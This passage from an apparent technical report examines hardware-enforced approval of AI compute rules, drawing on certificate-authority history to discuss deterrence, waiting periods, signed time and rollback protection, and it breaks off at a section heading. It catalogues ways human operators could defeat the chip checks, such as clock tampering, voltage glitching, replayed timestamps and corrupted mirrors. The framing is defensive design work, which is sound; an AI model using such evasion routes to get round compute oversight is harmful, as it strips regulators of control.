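As Aarne and Petrie point out, such an arrangement gives each signer power over the others. If every signer must agree, any one can block all updates, and because each set of rules expires, a single refusal could halt the whole industry. If a majority is enough and there are only three signers, two can combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto might even be desirable for AI research, so that it could continue only with the consent of every major power. They also propose keeping each signer's key inside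 a secure chip that numbers everything it signs, so that signers could not secretly approve two conflicting updates. A corrupt majority could still openly approve one bad update.

### Signers who made a mistake

All these calculations concern signers who know that the approval is harmful. A log is also useful when an authority has overlooked a gap in a specification. The authority will want to know about the gap and will probably withdraw the approval as soon as it does. Deterrence is irrelevant to such mistakes, so the size of the penalty hardly matters, except that fear of punishment might tempt staff to hide the error.

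Monitors are also likely to have more time to catch an honest mistake. In the midnight example, the operator already had a program that fitted the weakened specification. After an honest mistake, an attacker still has to find the gap, write a program that exploits it and prove that the program satisfies the specification. Monitors who read the entry on the first day can start looking for the gap as early as the attacker. But attackers can read the log too, and one who finds the gap first has no reason to report it.

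## Has exposure deterred certificate authorities?

Certificate authorities provide the longest record of how exposure affects signers. Researchers began scanning the web for their certificates in 2010, public certificate logs followed in 2013, and browser makers have since driven several authorities out of the business. If the threat of exposure deters signers, it should have deterred certificate authorities.

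### The penalty

Every browser relies on a list of certificate authorities it trusts. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a certificate from an authority outside Chrome's list can lead to a warning or an error page. Customers buy certificates to avoid this, so an authority removed from the list has little left to sell them. In the deterrence inequality, the penalty *F* is roughly the value of the authority's whole web-certificate business.

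Google's policy is that each certificate authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk, according to its 2025 announcement about two authorities. Google therefore does not have to prove wrongdoing before acting against an authority.

Sudden removal also breaks the websites of customers who did nothing wrong, so browser makers often set a cut-off date and accept older certificates until they expire. An authority could get around this by putting a false date on new certificates. The PKI Consortium, an industry body, reported that the Chinese authority WoSign did something similar when it backdated certificates that used an outdated algorithm. Browsers can now go by the date in the log's signed timestamp, which the authority does not control, so the logs help browser makers enforce the penalty as well as decide who deserves it.

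### Six authorities that lost their place

A hacker broke into DigiNotar in July 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*. Somebody used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and 300,000 Gmail users were apparently targeted, according to Packt's textbook chapter *Rogue CAs*. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month but did not tell the browser makers. They found out in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in record of the keys Google's own sites used. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Hicks points out that nobody compensated the people whose traffic the attacker had read.

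CT did not exist yet, and DigiNotar was itself a victim. Its fate warned other authorities against poor security and against hiding a break-in.

The logs first exposed Symantec in 2015, over its test certificates. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, searched the logs and found more than 100 further certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks, some of them in July 2016, only weeks after the rule took effect. Symantec knew that anyone could read its new certificates, yet it had not stopped a partner company from issuing bad ones in its name. This is the closest case to a direct test of whether compulsory logging deters bad issuance, and logging did poorly, although the fault looks more like negligence than fraud.

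Google proposed a gradual removal that March. In August, Symantec agreed to sell the business to DigiCert for $950 million and about 30% of DigiCert's shares. Symantec's owners therefore lost much less than DigiNotar's.

Entrust, an American authority, lost its place on Google's list of trusted authorities because of how it handled a mistake. In March 2024 it emerged that thousands of its certificates, more than 26,000 according to daily.dev's *WebPKI and You*, lacked a required web link to its policies. Anyone with a checking program could have found them in the logs. The omission endangered nobody, but the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates, and it took far longer to spare its customers the trouble of replacing them. Google announced the removal in June, citing years of broken promises to improve, and in January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a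 competitor, Sectigo.

In 2025, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and the Hungarian firm Netlock also lost the ability to sell new certificates that worked in Chrome by default. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) quotes Google's reason as "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year", so the decision did not rest on a single discovery in the logs. Certificates were a side business for Chunghwa, Taiwan's largest telephone company.

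The 2026 case began with an accident in April 2025, when the Indian authority eMudhra generated new signing keys and moved them between devices with a script its staff had written. One line of the script cut some of the keys down to numbers below 256, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* reports that one key was the number 4. Anyone could have worked out eight of the keys from public certificates and then impersonated any website. Nobody reported the flaw for about 18 months, during which eMudhra passed two rounds of audits. When a researcher known as Wayne told the browser makers on 17 October 2026, Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys within hours.

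The logs had not drawn anyone's attention to the flaw, but they were useful afterward. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that the logs contained no website certificates signed with the weak keys, so nobody could have used those keys against a browser that requires logging. Many other programs do not require logging, and nobody knows whether an attacker targeted them.

Within a week, eMudhra announced that it would leave the website security business. That business brought in only 1% of eMudhra's revenue, but the company's shares fell 40% in two days, according to *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026). Investors probably feared for the rest of the company, which leads India's digital signature market with a share of about 38%, according to The Indian Express' *Why Google, Mozilla, other browsers blocked eMudhra certificates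 over security lapse*. In early November, Chrome extended the removal to eMudhra's remaining root certificate because the company had not satisfactorily answered questions about how it handled its keys, according to Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026).

| Authority | Browser makers learn of the problem | Removal announced | New certificates rejected from | Time from discovery |
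|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 28 August 2011 | 29 August 2011 | The following days | Days |
| Symantec | September 2015 | March 2017 | 1 December 2017 | 26 months |
| Entrust | March 2024 | June 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | During the previous year | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 2 to 14 months |
| eMudhra, weak keys | 17 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | Hours |
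| eMudhra, remaining root | 17 October 2026 | Early November 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | 1 month |

Browser makers acted within days when an attacker could impersonate any website, but they took months or years to act on a pattern of poor conduct. The second case is closer to what a dishonest signer would fear.

A longer list gives similar results. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a database of 1,690 incidents from Mozilla's public tracker between 2014 and 2025, and 16 removals. In 10 of the 16 cases, the tracker already contained a pattern of earlier incidents. The median time from an authority's first incident to its removal was 3.2 years. A signer who discounts future penalties at 20% a year would give a penalty 3.2 years away about half its full weight.

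The same figures suggest roughly one removal for every hundred incidents. The ratio is crude, because most incidents did not deserve removal and some authorities had dozens of incidents. But an authority thinking about breaking a rule once could reasonably expect not to be removed.

### What the error counts measure

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), by Kumar, Wang and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how often certificate authorities make mistakes. The researchers built a *linter*, a program that checks a document against written rules, with 220 checks for certificates, and ran it on some 240 million of them. The share with errors fell steeply over time.

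| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Kumar and colleagues count about 140,000 errors among the 61 million certificates still valid on 23 July 2017 and give the rate as 0.02%, but dividing the two numbers gives 0.23%. The older certificates in that group probably explain the higher rate. An erratum to the paper also removes several authorities from the list of worst offenders, where a software bug had wrongly placed them. Neither correction changes the overall trend.

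The number of errors fell by about 264,000 between 2012 and 2017, and 95% of that fall had happened by 2015. Mandatory logging came too late to explain this, because Chrome did not require authorities to log ordinary certificates until 2018. Automated checking also came too late, since the first of the current linters appeared in early 2016. Scans of the web had already exposed many certificates by then, so fear of embarrassment may have contributed. But the industry had also adopted its first common standard for ordinary certificates in 2011, and one authority, GoDaddy, had stopped making a mistake that affected about 37,000 certificates.

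Between 2015 and 2017, the number of errors fell by about a third while the number of certificates grew almost fifteenfold. Much of the growth came from Let's Encrypt, a newcomer that issues certificates automatically and had made 13 errors in 37 million. The average error rate fell largely because Let's Encrypt took over most of the market. Nearly half of all issuing organisations still made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates.

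The years since 2018 are also hard to interpret. The PKI Consortium notes that mass logging began in the same year that the maximum certificate lifetime was cut to 825 days. Shorter lifetimes push customers towards automatic renewal, which leaves fewer chances for human error. Audits also became stricter and linters became common. Nobody has run the experiment needed to separate these causes, in which some authorities would log and others would not, with everything else equal.

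Newer figures from Mozilla's public tracker count incident reports instead of faulty certificates. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, found 136 reports open at some point between 1 January and 20 May 2024. Of these, 61 concerned badly issued website or authority certificates and 25 concerned late revocation. Mozilla (2025) reported roughly 160 incidents in a year, and Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, examined 141 reports from two months. The three counts don't cover comparable periods or use the same method, and one report can concern a single certificate or 26,000.

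Unmitigated Risk's database, which covers a longer period, shows that failures of governance, such as missing a disclosure deadline or breaching the authority's own policy, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025, while badly made certificates became a smaller share. *Root Causes 631*, a podcast episode from Sectigo, the company that bought Entrust's business, says that the number of reports remained very high by historical standards after the wave that preceded Entrust's removal. The removal did not visibly reduce other authorities' reported failures. It may have led them to report more of their failures, which would be an improvement even though it raised the count.

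### Abuse that a linter cannot see

These numbers are weak evidence about deliberate abuse because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a linter cannot check whether an authority properly verified who controls a website. A certificate for google.com that an authority knowingly sold to an impostor would count as correct if its fields followed the rules.

Some authorities have broken the rules on purpose. SSLMate lists CNNIC, a Chinese authority, which in 2015 knowingly gave an unqualified company the power to issue certificates for any website. The company forged certificates for Google's sites, and browsers stopped trusting CNNIC. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, analyzed more than 1,300 instances and found several authorities whose business models put selling certificates ahead of following the rules. SSLMate's list ends in 2018, so it cannot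 show whether deliberate abuse became rarer once logging was widespread.

Wilson, who manages Mozilla's programme for certificate authorities, attributes most of the incidents in early 2026 to gaps in automation, not recklessness. When another mailing list member asked whether he had included reports of security flaws, which Mozilla may keep private, he replied that he had looked only at the compliance category. A corrupt signer would also avoid producing a report, for example by not logging the certificate. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that exposure deters dishonest signers.

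Small authorities attract less attention. Kumar and colleagues found that, among the larger half of the organisations, those with more errors were mentioned more often on the main public mailing list, with a correlation of 0.88. They found no such pattern among small ones, though 18 organisations had errors in every certificate they had issued. A signing authority for AI would issue only a few approvals, but it would attract far more attention than a small certificate authority.

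### Certainty and speed

Research on crime gives some reason to expect that a severe but rarely imposed penalty will be a weak deterrent. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concludes that the chance of being caught deters far more consistently than the severity of the sentence. Lengthening already long prison terms adds little deterrence. The evidence is mostly about the chance of arrest, for example when police patrol high-crime areas, and much less about the chance of conviction after an arrest.

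For signers, this favours a log with good monitors over a harsher law. But most offenders in these studies were not officials who had planned their offence for months with professional advice. Such an official might well consider the chance that anyone would act on a detection, as well as the chance of being detected.

Nagin had much less evidence on the speed of punishment. One hopeful example was HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii in which a judge warned drug offenders that every failed drug test would mean a few days in jail, starting almost at once. In a randomised trial, 21% of them were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% under ordinary probation. A later trial with about 1,500 people at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no significant reduction in arrests. Quick punishment may have worked in Hawaii because of the particular judge or how the court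 ran the programme.

HOPE also punished people repeatedly for small violations, so they could learn from experience that the threat was real. Someone who intends to sign one harmful approval will never have that experience. The nearest equivalent would be for overseers to respond promptly to an authority's minor breaches, such as publishing an entry late, so that signers come to expect a response to serious ones. The tracker suggests that overseers of certificate authorities have instead become less responsive. According to Unmitigated Risk, Mozilla took part in the discussion of 79% of incidents in 2017 but 8% in 2025, when Chrome took part in 18%.

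### Counting the gravel in village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) tested whether the certainty of an audit changes officials' behaviour, in an experiment covering 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for officials in randomly chosen villages to learn before work began that auditors would certainly examine their project and that the results would be read out at a public village meeting.

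Corrupt officials do not report what they steal, so Olken measured it independently. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used these data to estimate what the roads had actually cost, and counted the difference from the official cost as missing money. About 28% was missing without the promised audit, and the audits reduced this by about eight percentage points.

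Guaranteed audits therefore reduced losses considerably, but about a fifth of the money still disappeared. Auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which rarely proved theft, so officials who knew they would be audited could still hope to go unpunished. Some also benefited through their families, as relatives of project officials were more likely to get paid work on the roads in audited villages. Similarly, a signer who knows that monitors compare each new specification with the last one might hide a harmful change where the comparison is least likely to reveal it.

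Olken also tested public exposure. In other randomly chosen villages, organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villagers received forms for anonymous comments. On average this made little difference. It reduced missing wages, which villagers could check against their own pay, but hardly affected missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost.

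Website owners can recognise a false certificate for their own site and have a reason to complain, as villagers did about missing wages in the Indonesian road experiment. A bad AI approval is more like missing gravel, because it could harm everybody but gives no particular person a reason to spend a week checking it. An authority that relied on volunteers to read its log would be repeating the experiment's less effective method. Paying independent experts to examine every approval, and telling the signers beforehand, would be closer to the audits that worked.

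The comparison does support publishing the log where the official auditors are corrupt. In the survey of transparency logs, Hicks cites research showing that open data can help the public get around corrupt auditors in countries without effective regulation.

### An authority that nobody can replace

Browser makers can drop a certificate authority because websites can buy certificates elsewhere. An AI approval authority might be the only one, and backed by a government. If chipmakers stopped accepting its key, every data centre that needed a new approval would have to wait, so a signer might doubt that chipmakers would ever do it.

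Size and government backing have made certificate authorities harder to remove. Symantec and its brands had issued about one in twelve of the valid certificates that Kumar and colleagues examined in 2017, and removing Symantec took much longer than removing DigiNotar. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, at the government's request, but blocked them a few days later when the government withdrew its assurances. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) record links to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded.

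With several competing approval authorities, it would be easier to drop one. But if chips accepted a signature from any of them, an operator with a dangerous program would go to the most lenient, much as the jabber.ru attacker needed only one certificate authority to accept the evidence. A better arrangement might be a standby authority whose key the chips accept only after the chipmaker has withdrawn the first one. Somebody would have to keep the standby's staff trained and its key safe for years while it signed nothing.

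The cut-off date that browser makers use would also suit AI approvals. Chips could reject any specification logged after a certain date and still accept older ones, except any that reviewers had found harmful. A website needs a new certificate every few months, but a data centre could run ordinary work under an old specification for much longer if it did not expire. Dropping an authority would therefore disrupt honest users less, so the threat to drop it would be more credible.

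Browser makers can punish certificate authorities for improperly issued certificates, but they have no power over the employees responsible. The record of certificate authorities therefore contains almost no evidence about what deters individuals, and it cannot show how well prosecution or the loss of a bond would deter an official who plans to leave anyway.

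## How would a chip enforce a waiting period before an approval takes effect?

An official who is about to leave her job may not mind that monitors will eventually expose her. A compulsory *waiting period* between the logging of her approval and its *activation*, when chips begin to accept it, gives monitors time to object even if she doesn't fear exposure. The data centre's operator would have little use for the approval during that time. The chips have to enforce the wait themselves because it restrains both the authority and the operator, and neither can be trusted to keep to it.

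### The activation check

To activate a new specification, the operator would give the chip the approval and some supporting documents. With a seven-day wait, the check could run as follows.

1. The chip checks the authority's signature on the specification.
2. It checks the proof that the log contains the specification, and the signatures of the mirrors that have published the full text. Each mirror dates its signature.
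3. It takes the latest of these dates as the start of the wait, adds seven days, and checks that this moment has passed.
4. It checks a signed statement that no valid objection to the approval exists.
5. If every check succeeds, it activates the specification and starts accepting programs with a proof that they satisfy it. If any check fails, it keeps enforcing the old specification.

Step 3 uses the latest date because a dishonest mirror could date its signature a week early. If the chip requires three mirrors, all three would have to backdate their signatures to shorten the wait. The wait starts when the mirrors publish the text, so a slow log does not reduce the time monitors have to read it.

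Because the dates are in the documents, the chip does not need to have been running, or even to have existed, when the wait began. A data centre can install new chips on the sixth day of the wait without restarting it.

An attacker with physical access might try to make the chip skip the waiting-period check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a known attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, so that a false signature passes. The same attack might work when the chip compares two dates. A common defence is to repeat important steps and look for inconsistent results.

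### Why silence cannot count as consent

A chip that activated the approval unless it received an objection would be simpler but easy to defeat, because the operator could block an objection, like a withdrawal, by unplugging the network cable for a week. For the same reason, Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

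The chip therefore needs an explicit statement that nobody has objected, dated after the wait ends. Without the date requirement, the operator could collect the statement an hour after the approval was logged, before anyone had read the approval. If the operator blocks the statement, the approval stays inactive.

A single office that issued these statements would be an obvious target for bribery. An alternative is a public register of objections that several mirrors copy. An ordinary transparency log allows efficient proofs that an entry is present, but not that one is missing. The register could therefore give each approval a fixed place in its tree of hashes that stays empty until someone objects. The hashes on the path from an empty place to the root would then prove that the register contains no objection to that approval.

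The proof covers only objections that reached the register. Monitors should therefore be able to file an objection with any mirror, and a mirror that has received an objection should not sign a root that omits it. If chips require signatures from three of five mirrors, an attacker has to corrupt three of them to hide an objection that all five received. Requiring all five signatures would protect better against corruption, but one broken server would then stop every activation. A later section covers who may file a valid objection.

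### How a chip could know the time

An operator who can set a chip's clock forward can make an approval take effect early. If the operator moves the clock ahead by a week on Monday morning, step 3 succeeds within minutes of the signature, unless the chip checks the time against another source.

Rules that expire after three months also work only if the chip can detect that three months have passed. An attacker wants the chip's clock to be ahead of real time to shorten a wait, and behind it to keep using expired rules.

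An *onboard clock* needs no outside connection. An ordinary crystal clock might gain or lose 20 seconds in every million, or about 12 seconds in seven days, which is harmless. The dangers are tampering and loss of power. If the clock's battery dies, the chip cannot tell how long it was off, so it should refuse to activate anything until it gets the time from another source.

As an alternative, *Technical Options* mentions a *cycle counter*, which measures time by counting the chip's own operating cycles. It notes that an operator could secretly leave the chip unused to save up permitted running time. That would delay the expiry of old rules, but it would only lengthen a waiting period. However, an operator who could run the counter 20% too fast would cut a seven-day wait to less than six days.

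*Signed time* comes from outside organisations that sign the current date and time. An honest signer does not date a message in the future, so if one has signed a message dated 00:05 on Monday, it is now at least 00:05 on Monday. An attacker who replays an old message can only make the chip's estimate of the time too early, which prolongs the wait. The mirrors' dated signatures on the register of objections are therefore enough to show that the wait is over, and the chip can carry out step 3 without its own clock.

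A chip that relies on signed dates is vulnerable to signers who lie. Suppose it collects dates from five organisations, at most two of which are dishonest. If it uses the third-latest date, the result cannot be ahead of the real time, because at least one of the three latest dates comes from an honest signer. Three dishonest signers could defeat this, so the organisations should not all answer to the same government.

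Replayed messages are a greater problem for expiry, because an operator could keep showing the chip last month's date. The chip can prevent this by sending a random number and accepting only a signed reply that includes it, since nobody could have signed that reply before the chip chose the number. This requires two-way communication.

Some data centres isolate their chips to prevent leaks of secrets. For these, *Technical Options* suggests delivering permissions through *data diodes*, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A *one-way broadcast* of signed time could arrive by the same route. But the chip could not send out a random number to check that the broadcast was current, so the operator could record it and play it back later. A delayed broadcast cannot end a wait early, but it can keep expired rules in use, so an isolated chip also needs its own clock.

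| Source of time | How an attacker could end a wait early | How an attacker could keep expired rules in use |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard clock | Tamper with the clock to set it forward | Tamper with the clock to slow or stop it |
| Cycle counter | Run the counter too fast | Leave the chip idle |
| Signed time from several parties | Corrupt enough signers | Replay old dates, unless the chip sends a random number |
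| One-way broadcast | Corrupt enough signers | Delay or withhold the broadcast |

A chip could accept an approval only when both signed dates and its own clock show that the waiting period has ended. An attacker would then have to corrupt several organisations and tamper with every chip. However, an honest data centre could not activate new approvals on a chip with a broken clock until someone repaired the clock.

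### What flexHEG's update process leaves out

The closest design for AI chips is in the flexHEG reports. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes a simple way to update the rules. Every member of a fixed group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, has to sign each update. Each update has a set lifetime, for example three months, which the chip tracks with an onboard clock. If the operator has not installed a new update by then, the chip locks or falls back on a more restrictive basic set of rules.

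*Rollback protection* stops the operator from returning to older rules. The chip keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses any version that is too old. Without it, Aarne and Petrie point out, a chip owner could prove that it had installed the latest update, then secretly go back to the old rules and break the new ones.

This arrangement sets a deadline for adopting new rules but no earliest date. None of the update procedures in the three reports includes a minimum wait between signing and activation, so a chip could install an update as soon as the last approver signed it.

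*Technical Options* proposes a long delay for a different purpose. A developer might try to evade a limit on training computation by stopping at the limit and feeding the half-trained model into a "new" training run as if it were ordinary data. To slow this down, chips could reject outside data until it was, say, three months old. The operator would prove the data's age by showing that its hash had appeared in a public blockchain at least that long ago. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ in this way would take at least 30 months. A chip could use the same kind of evidence to check the age of an approval.

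FlexHEG may leave out a waiting period because it relies on agreement among rival states. A harmful update that helped one state would need signatures from the others, who would have a reason to read it before signing. A wait adds more protection when one authority can sign alone. But even an update signed by every state may contain a mistake, and publishing it for a week before it takes effect would let outside experts look for one.

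If flexHEG added a seven-day wait to rules with a 90-day lifetime, the approvers would have to publish each update by day 83, or the old rules would expire before the new ones took effect. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for owners who voluntarily bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. If the owners promise to renew early, the others would learn of a missed renewal while the old commitment is still in force.

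The chip should also update its stored version number only when the new rules take effect. If it updated the number when the new rules arrived, an objection could leave the chip unable to use either the old rules or the new ones.

Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the current rules if the whole group cannot agree on new ones. They warn that after all the approvers sign a stricter update, some could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in their own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a stricter update exists. If chips accepted only logged extensions, the other approvers could see the extension, and a seven-day wait would give them time to object before the old rules ran out.

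### Loosening waits, tightening is immediate

Chips should apply stricter rules immediately and delay only looser ones. The delay gives people time to stop an approval from doing harm. A stricter rule doesn't need this delay because it cannot permit anything the old rule forbade. If the authority finds a gap in a specification, a seven-day wait before closing it would give attackers another week to use it.

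The chip cannot rely on the authority to say whether a change tightens the specification, since a corrupt signer would call every change a tightening. But proof-checking hardware can check a proof that every program satisfying the new specification, *S′*, also satisfies the old one, *S*, which is the same proof a monitor might look for. The chip would activate *S′* immediately only if it came with such a proof. The weakened specification in the midnight example could not have one, because it allows certain chips to run programs without the safeguards that *S* requires, so the signer cannot avoid the wait.

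If a change is stricter in one way and looser in another, the chips could require programs to satisfy both *S* and *S′* during the wait, then drop *S* after seven days if nobody had objected. The new restrictions would apply on the first day and the new permissions on the eighth.

Letting tighter specifications take effect immediately also creates a risk. A specification that no program can satisfy passes the test for tightening, because it permits nothing that *S* forbids. One careless or malicious signature could therefore stop every data centre within minutes, and restoring the old specification would take a week because it would count as loosening. Requiring several signers, as flexHEG does, makes this less likely but also slows genuine repairs.

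Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite arrangement, which they call a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. It would be fairly easy to build, because the chips would never force anyone to install an update, and users would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect chip owners from oppressive new rules. Aarne and Petrie also imagine using it after a serious AI incident. The rules would at first forbid nearly all large workloads, and the approvers would then add exceptions for types of work they considered safe.

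A ratchet would make waiting periods more important. Every change would loosen the rules, so all changes would have to wait. Users would have a reason to install a harmful exception quickly, and nobody could force them to install a correction afterwards. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the same problem applies to security flaws in the original rules.

### A change to the wait must itself wait

Under *Technical Options*, an update can change how chips accept later updates, including who may sign them and how many signatures they need. If an update could also shorten the waiting period immediately, a corrupt signer could avoid the wait with two signatures, the first to cut it to zero and the second to approve a dangerous program.

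Designers of smart contracts have already dealt with this problem. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes reusable code for such contracts, provides a component called AccessManager, which controls who may change a contract and how long they must wait. When somebody shortens another person's delay, the old delay keeps its effect for a time. If the delay falls from *D* to a smaller value *d*, the change takes effect only after

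*D* − *d*

If someone shortens a person's delay from *D* to *d*, AccessManager waits *D* − *d* before applying the change. An action scheduled at that moment must still wait for *d*, so the total is (*D* − *d*) + *d* = *D*, and nobody can get an action through sooner by shortening the delay first. A longer delay for a person takes effect at once. For some other delays, AccessManager also makes every change wait at least five days by default.

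If the waiting period for approvals were cut from seven days to one, the change would take effect after six days, the difference between the two. The signer could then log a harmful specification, which would become active on the seventh day, so monitors would have only one day to read it. Making the change wait the full seven days would delay the specification by a day but give monitors no more time to read it. Monitors would therefore have to treat a shorter wait as harmful in itself and object before it took effect.

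The same rule has to cover every other part of the check. A signer could weaken it by adding a mirror run by an ally, replacing the organisations that sign the time, or reducing the number of signatures that the chip requires. The chip should delay each of these changes for as long as it delays a looser specification.

A waiting period is easier to build than the limits on future rules that Petrie and colleagues doubted, because the chip only has to check signatures and compare dates. But the code that does this must be in a part of the chip that an ordinary update cannot replace immediately. If nobody could ever replace the code, a bug would be permanent. Allowing updates to it after a full waiting period avoids this, though fixing a bug would still take at least a week.

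### Thirty days for a new root key

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, has used a similar wait since long before anyone proposed logs for AI approvals. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures to the answers. Programs called *resolvers*, which look up addresses for users, check these signatures by starting from a key they already trust, usually the key for the DNS root.

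*Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007, RFC 5011) describes how resolvers can adopt a replacement key without anyone installing it by hand. The owner publishes the new key in a list signed with a key that resolvers already trust. After receiving the new key, a resolver waits at least 30 days before trusting it.

The wait guards against someone who steals a trusted key. Without it, the thief could use the stolen key to introduce a new key of their own, and resolvers would go on trusting the new key after the owner had revoked the stolen one. The 30 days give the owner time to notice. The resolver cancels the wait and has to start again if, during this time, it sees a validly signed list without the new key or the owner revokes all the keys that vouched for the new key.

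After the 30 days, the resolver must fetch the list again and find the new key still in it, so an attacker cannot succeed just by cutting the resolver off. A chip would need a dated statement at the end of its wait for the same reason. The resolver stops trusting a revoked key as soon as it sees the revocation, so this system also delays new trust and withdraws old trust immediately.

StJohns presents the wait as a partial solution. An attacker who holds a trusted key and controls everything one resolver receives could show that resolver a false list for 30 days. Chips that require signatures from several mirrors would be harder to deceive this way.

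Each resolver also has to keep its own count of the 30 days and remember it after a restart. The root key was first replaced in October 2018, a year later than planned, after data suggested that too many resolvers had not yet adopted the new key. The activation check for chips doesn't need such a count because the dates are in the documents.

*Accountable Key Infrastructure (AKI)* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2013), a proposal for website certificates, applies a wait more selectively. A site's owner can state which authorities may certify the site and how many of them must sign. A replacement certificate that meets these conditions can take effect normally. One that does not, perhaps because the owner has lost a key, must go through a "cool-off" period, during which the real owner can dispute it.

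This spares most honest owners the delay, but it only works if someone has stated the conditions in advance. An authority for AI approvals could similarly exempt routine changes, such as a specification identical to the last one except for a later expiry date. The exemption would have to be narrow, because a corrupt signer would try to make a harmful change fit it.

### The midnight approval under a seven-day wait

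Suppose the chips in the midnight example enforce a seven-day wait. At 00:00 on Monday, the authority signs the weakened specification, and the mirrors publish it within seconds. The operator already has its program and its proof, but the chips won't accept the specification until 00:00 the following Monday.

In the good case, a monitoring program flags the exempted serial numbers by 01:00. Reviewers find out who owns the chips and file an objection at about 01:00 on Tuesday, almost six days before the approval could take effect. The operator's program therefore never starts, whereas without the wait it could have run for 25 hours before the objection.

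The operator has several ways to try to get around the objection.

- It could disconnect the chips so that they never receive the objection, but they would then also lack the statement they need for activation.
- It could save a statement from Monday morning, before anyone had objected, but the chips would reject it because its date falls before the end of the wait.
- It could set the chips' clocks forward, but the chips take the time from the mirrors' signatures.
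- It could ask the signer to shorten the wait, but that change would have to wait too.

The remaining options are to corrupt enough mirrors or to break into the chips.

In general, the approval never takes effect if

notice + judge + object < *D*

where *D* is the waiting period and *object* is the time needed to file a valid objection. Unlike the exposure window, the sum leaves out the time until chips apply a withdrawal, because a chip that has not activated the approval has nothing to withdraw.

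In the poor case, the mirrors publish the specification at 00:00 on Tuesday, so the wait ends a week later. The signer has again timed the publication to fall just after a weekly scan, so the monitors don't read the entry until the wait is ending. They need five days to judge it and one more to act. By then the approval has been active for six days, which is more than enough time for one dangerous query. Daily scans would cut the time from publication to action to seven days, which is as long as the wait and leaves no margin.

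If monitors took 99 days to notice the approval, as long as people took to notice the oldest Fina certificate still in force, the wait would only postpone the harm by a week. In the six-week project described earlier, only the last hour needs the covert approval, so an operator who expected the wait could request the approval at the end of the fifth week and still finish on time.

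## Have waiting periods stopped attacks where they are used?

Programmers have begun to wait before adopting new versions of the software they build on, and many smart contracts have for years delayed changes by their own administrators. Past attacks on both show how often the delay gave people enough time and what went wrong when it didn't.

### Age limits for software packages

Most programs depend on *packages*, which are bundles of code that other people wrote. Package managers download them from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automated systems may install it within minutes. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it examined had used at least one package version within a day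 of its release.

An age limit, or *cooldown*, makes the package manager ignore versions younger than a chosen age. The registry still publishes new versions as usual, so in the meantime anyone can inspect them and the registry can remove any that are malicious. This is much like the waiting period for chips, except that each user decides whether to have one.

Renovate, a tool that proposes updates, has offered a waiting period since 2019. Its makers added it for stability, because npm lets publishers withdraw a version within 72 hours, which can break programs that already use it. After a series of attacks in 2025, other toolmakers added age limits for security. The JavaScript package managers pnpm and Yarn did so in September 2025, and Willison dates the equivalent settings in Python's pip and in npm's own tool to January and February 2026.

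Few projects used waiting periods at first. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. In the first ten months after GitHub released the waiting-period setting, 135 adopted it. About 64% of the general delays they chose were seven days long. The researchers excluded one project because its owner had typed the wrong name for the setting, so its apparent four-day wait delayed nothing. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default, according to Aviatrix, a security company.

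### How many attacks a wait would have avoided

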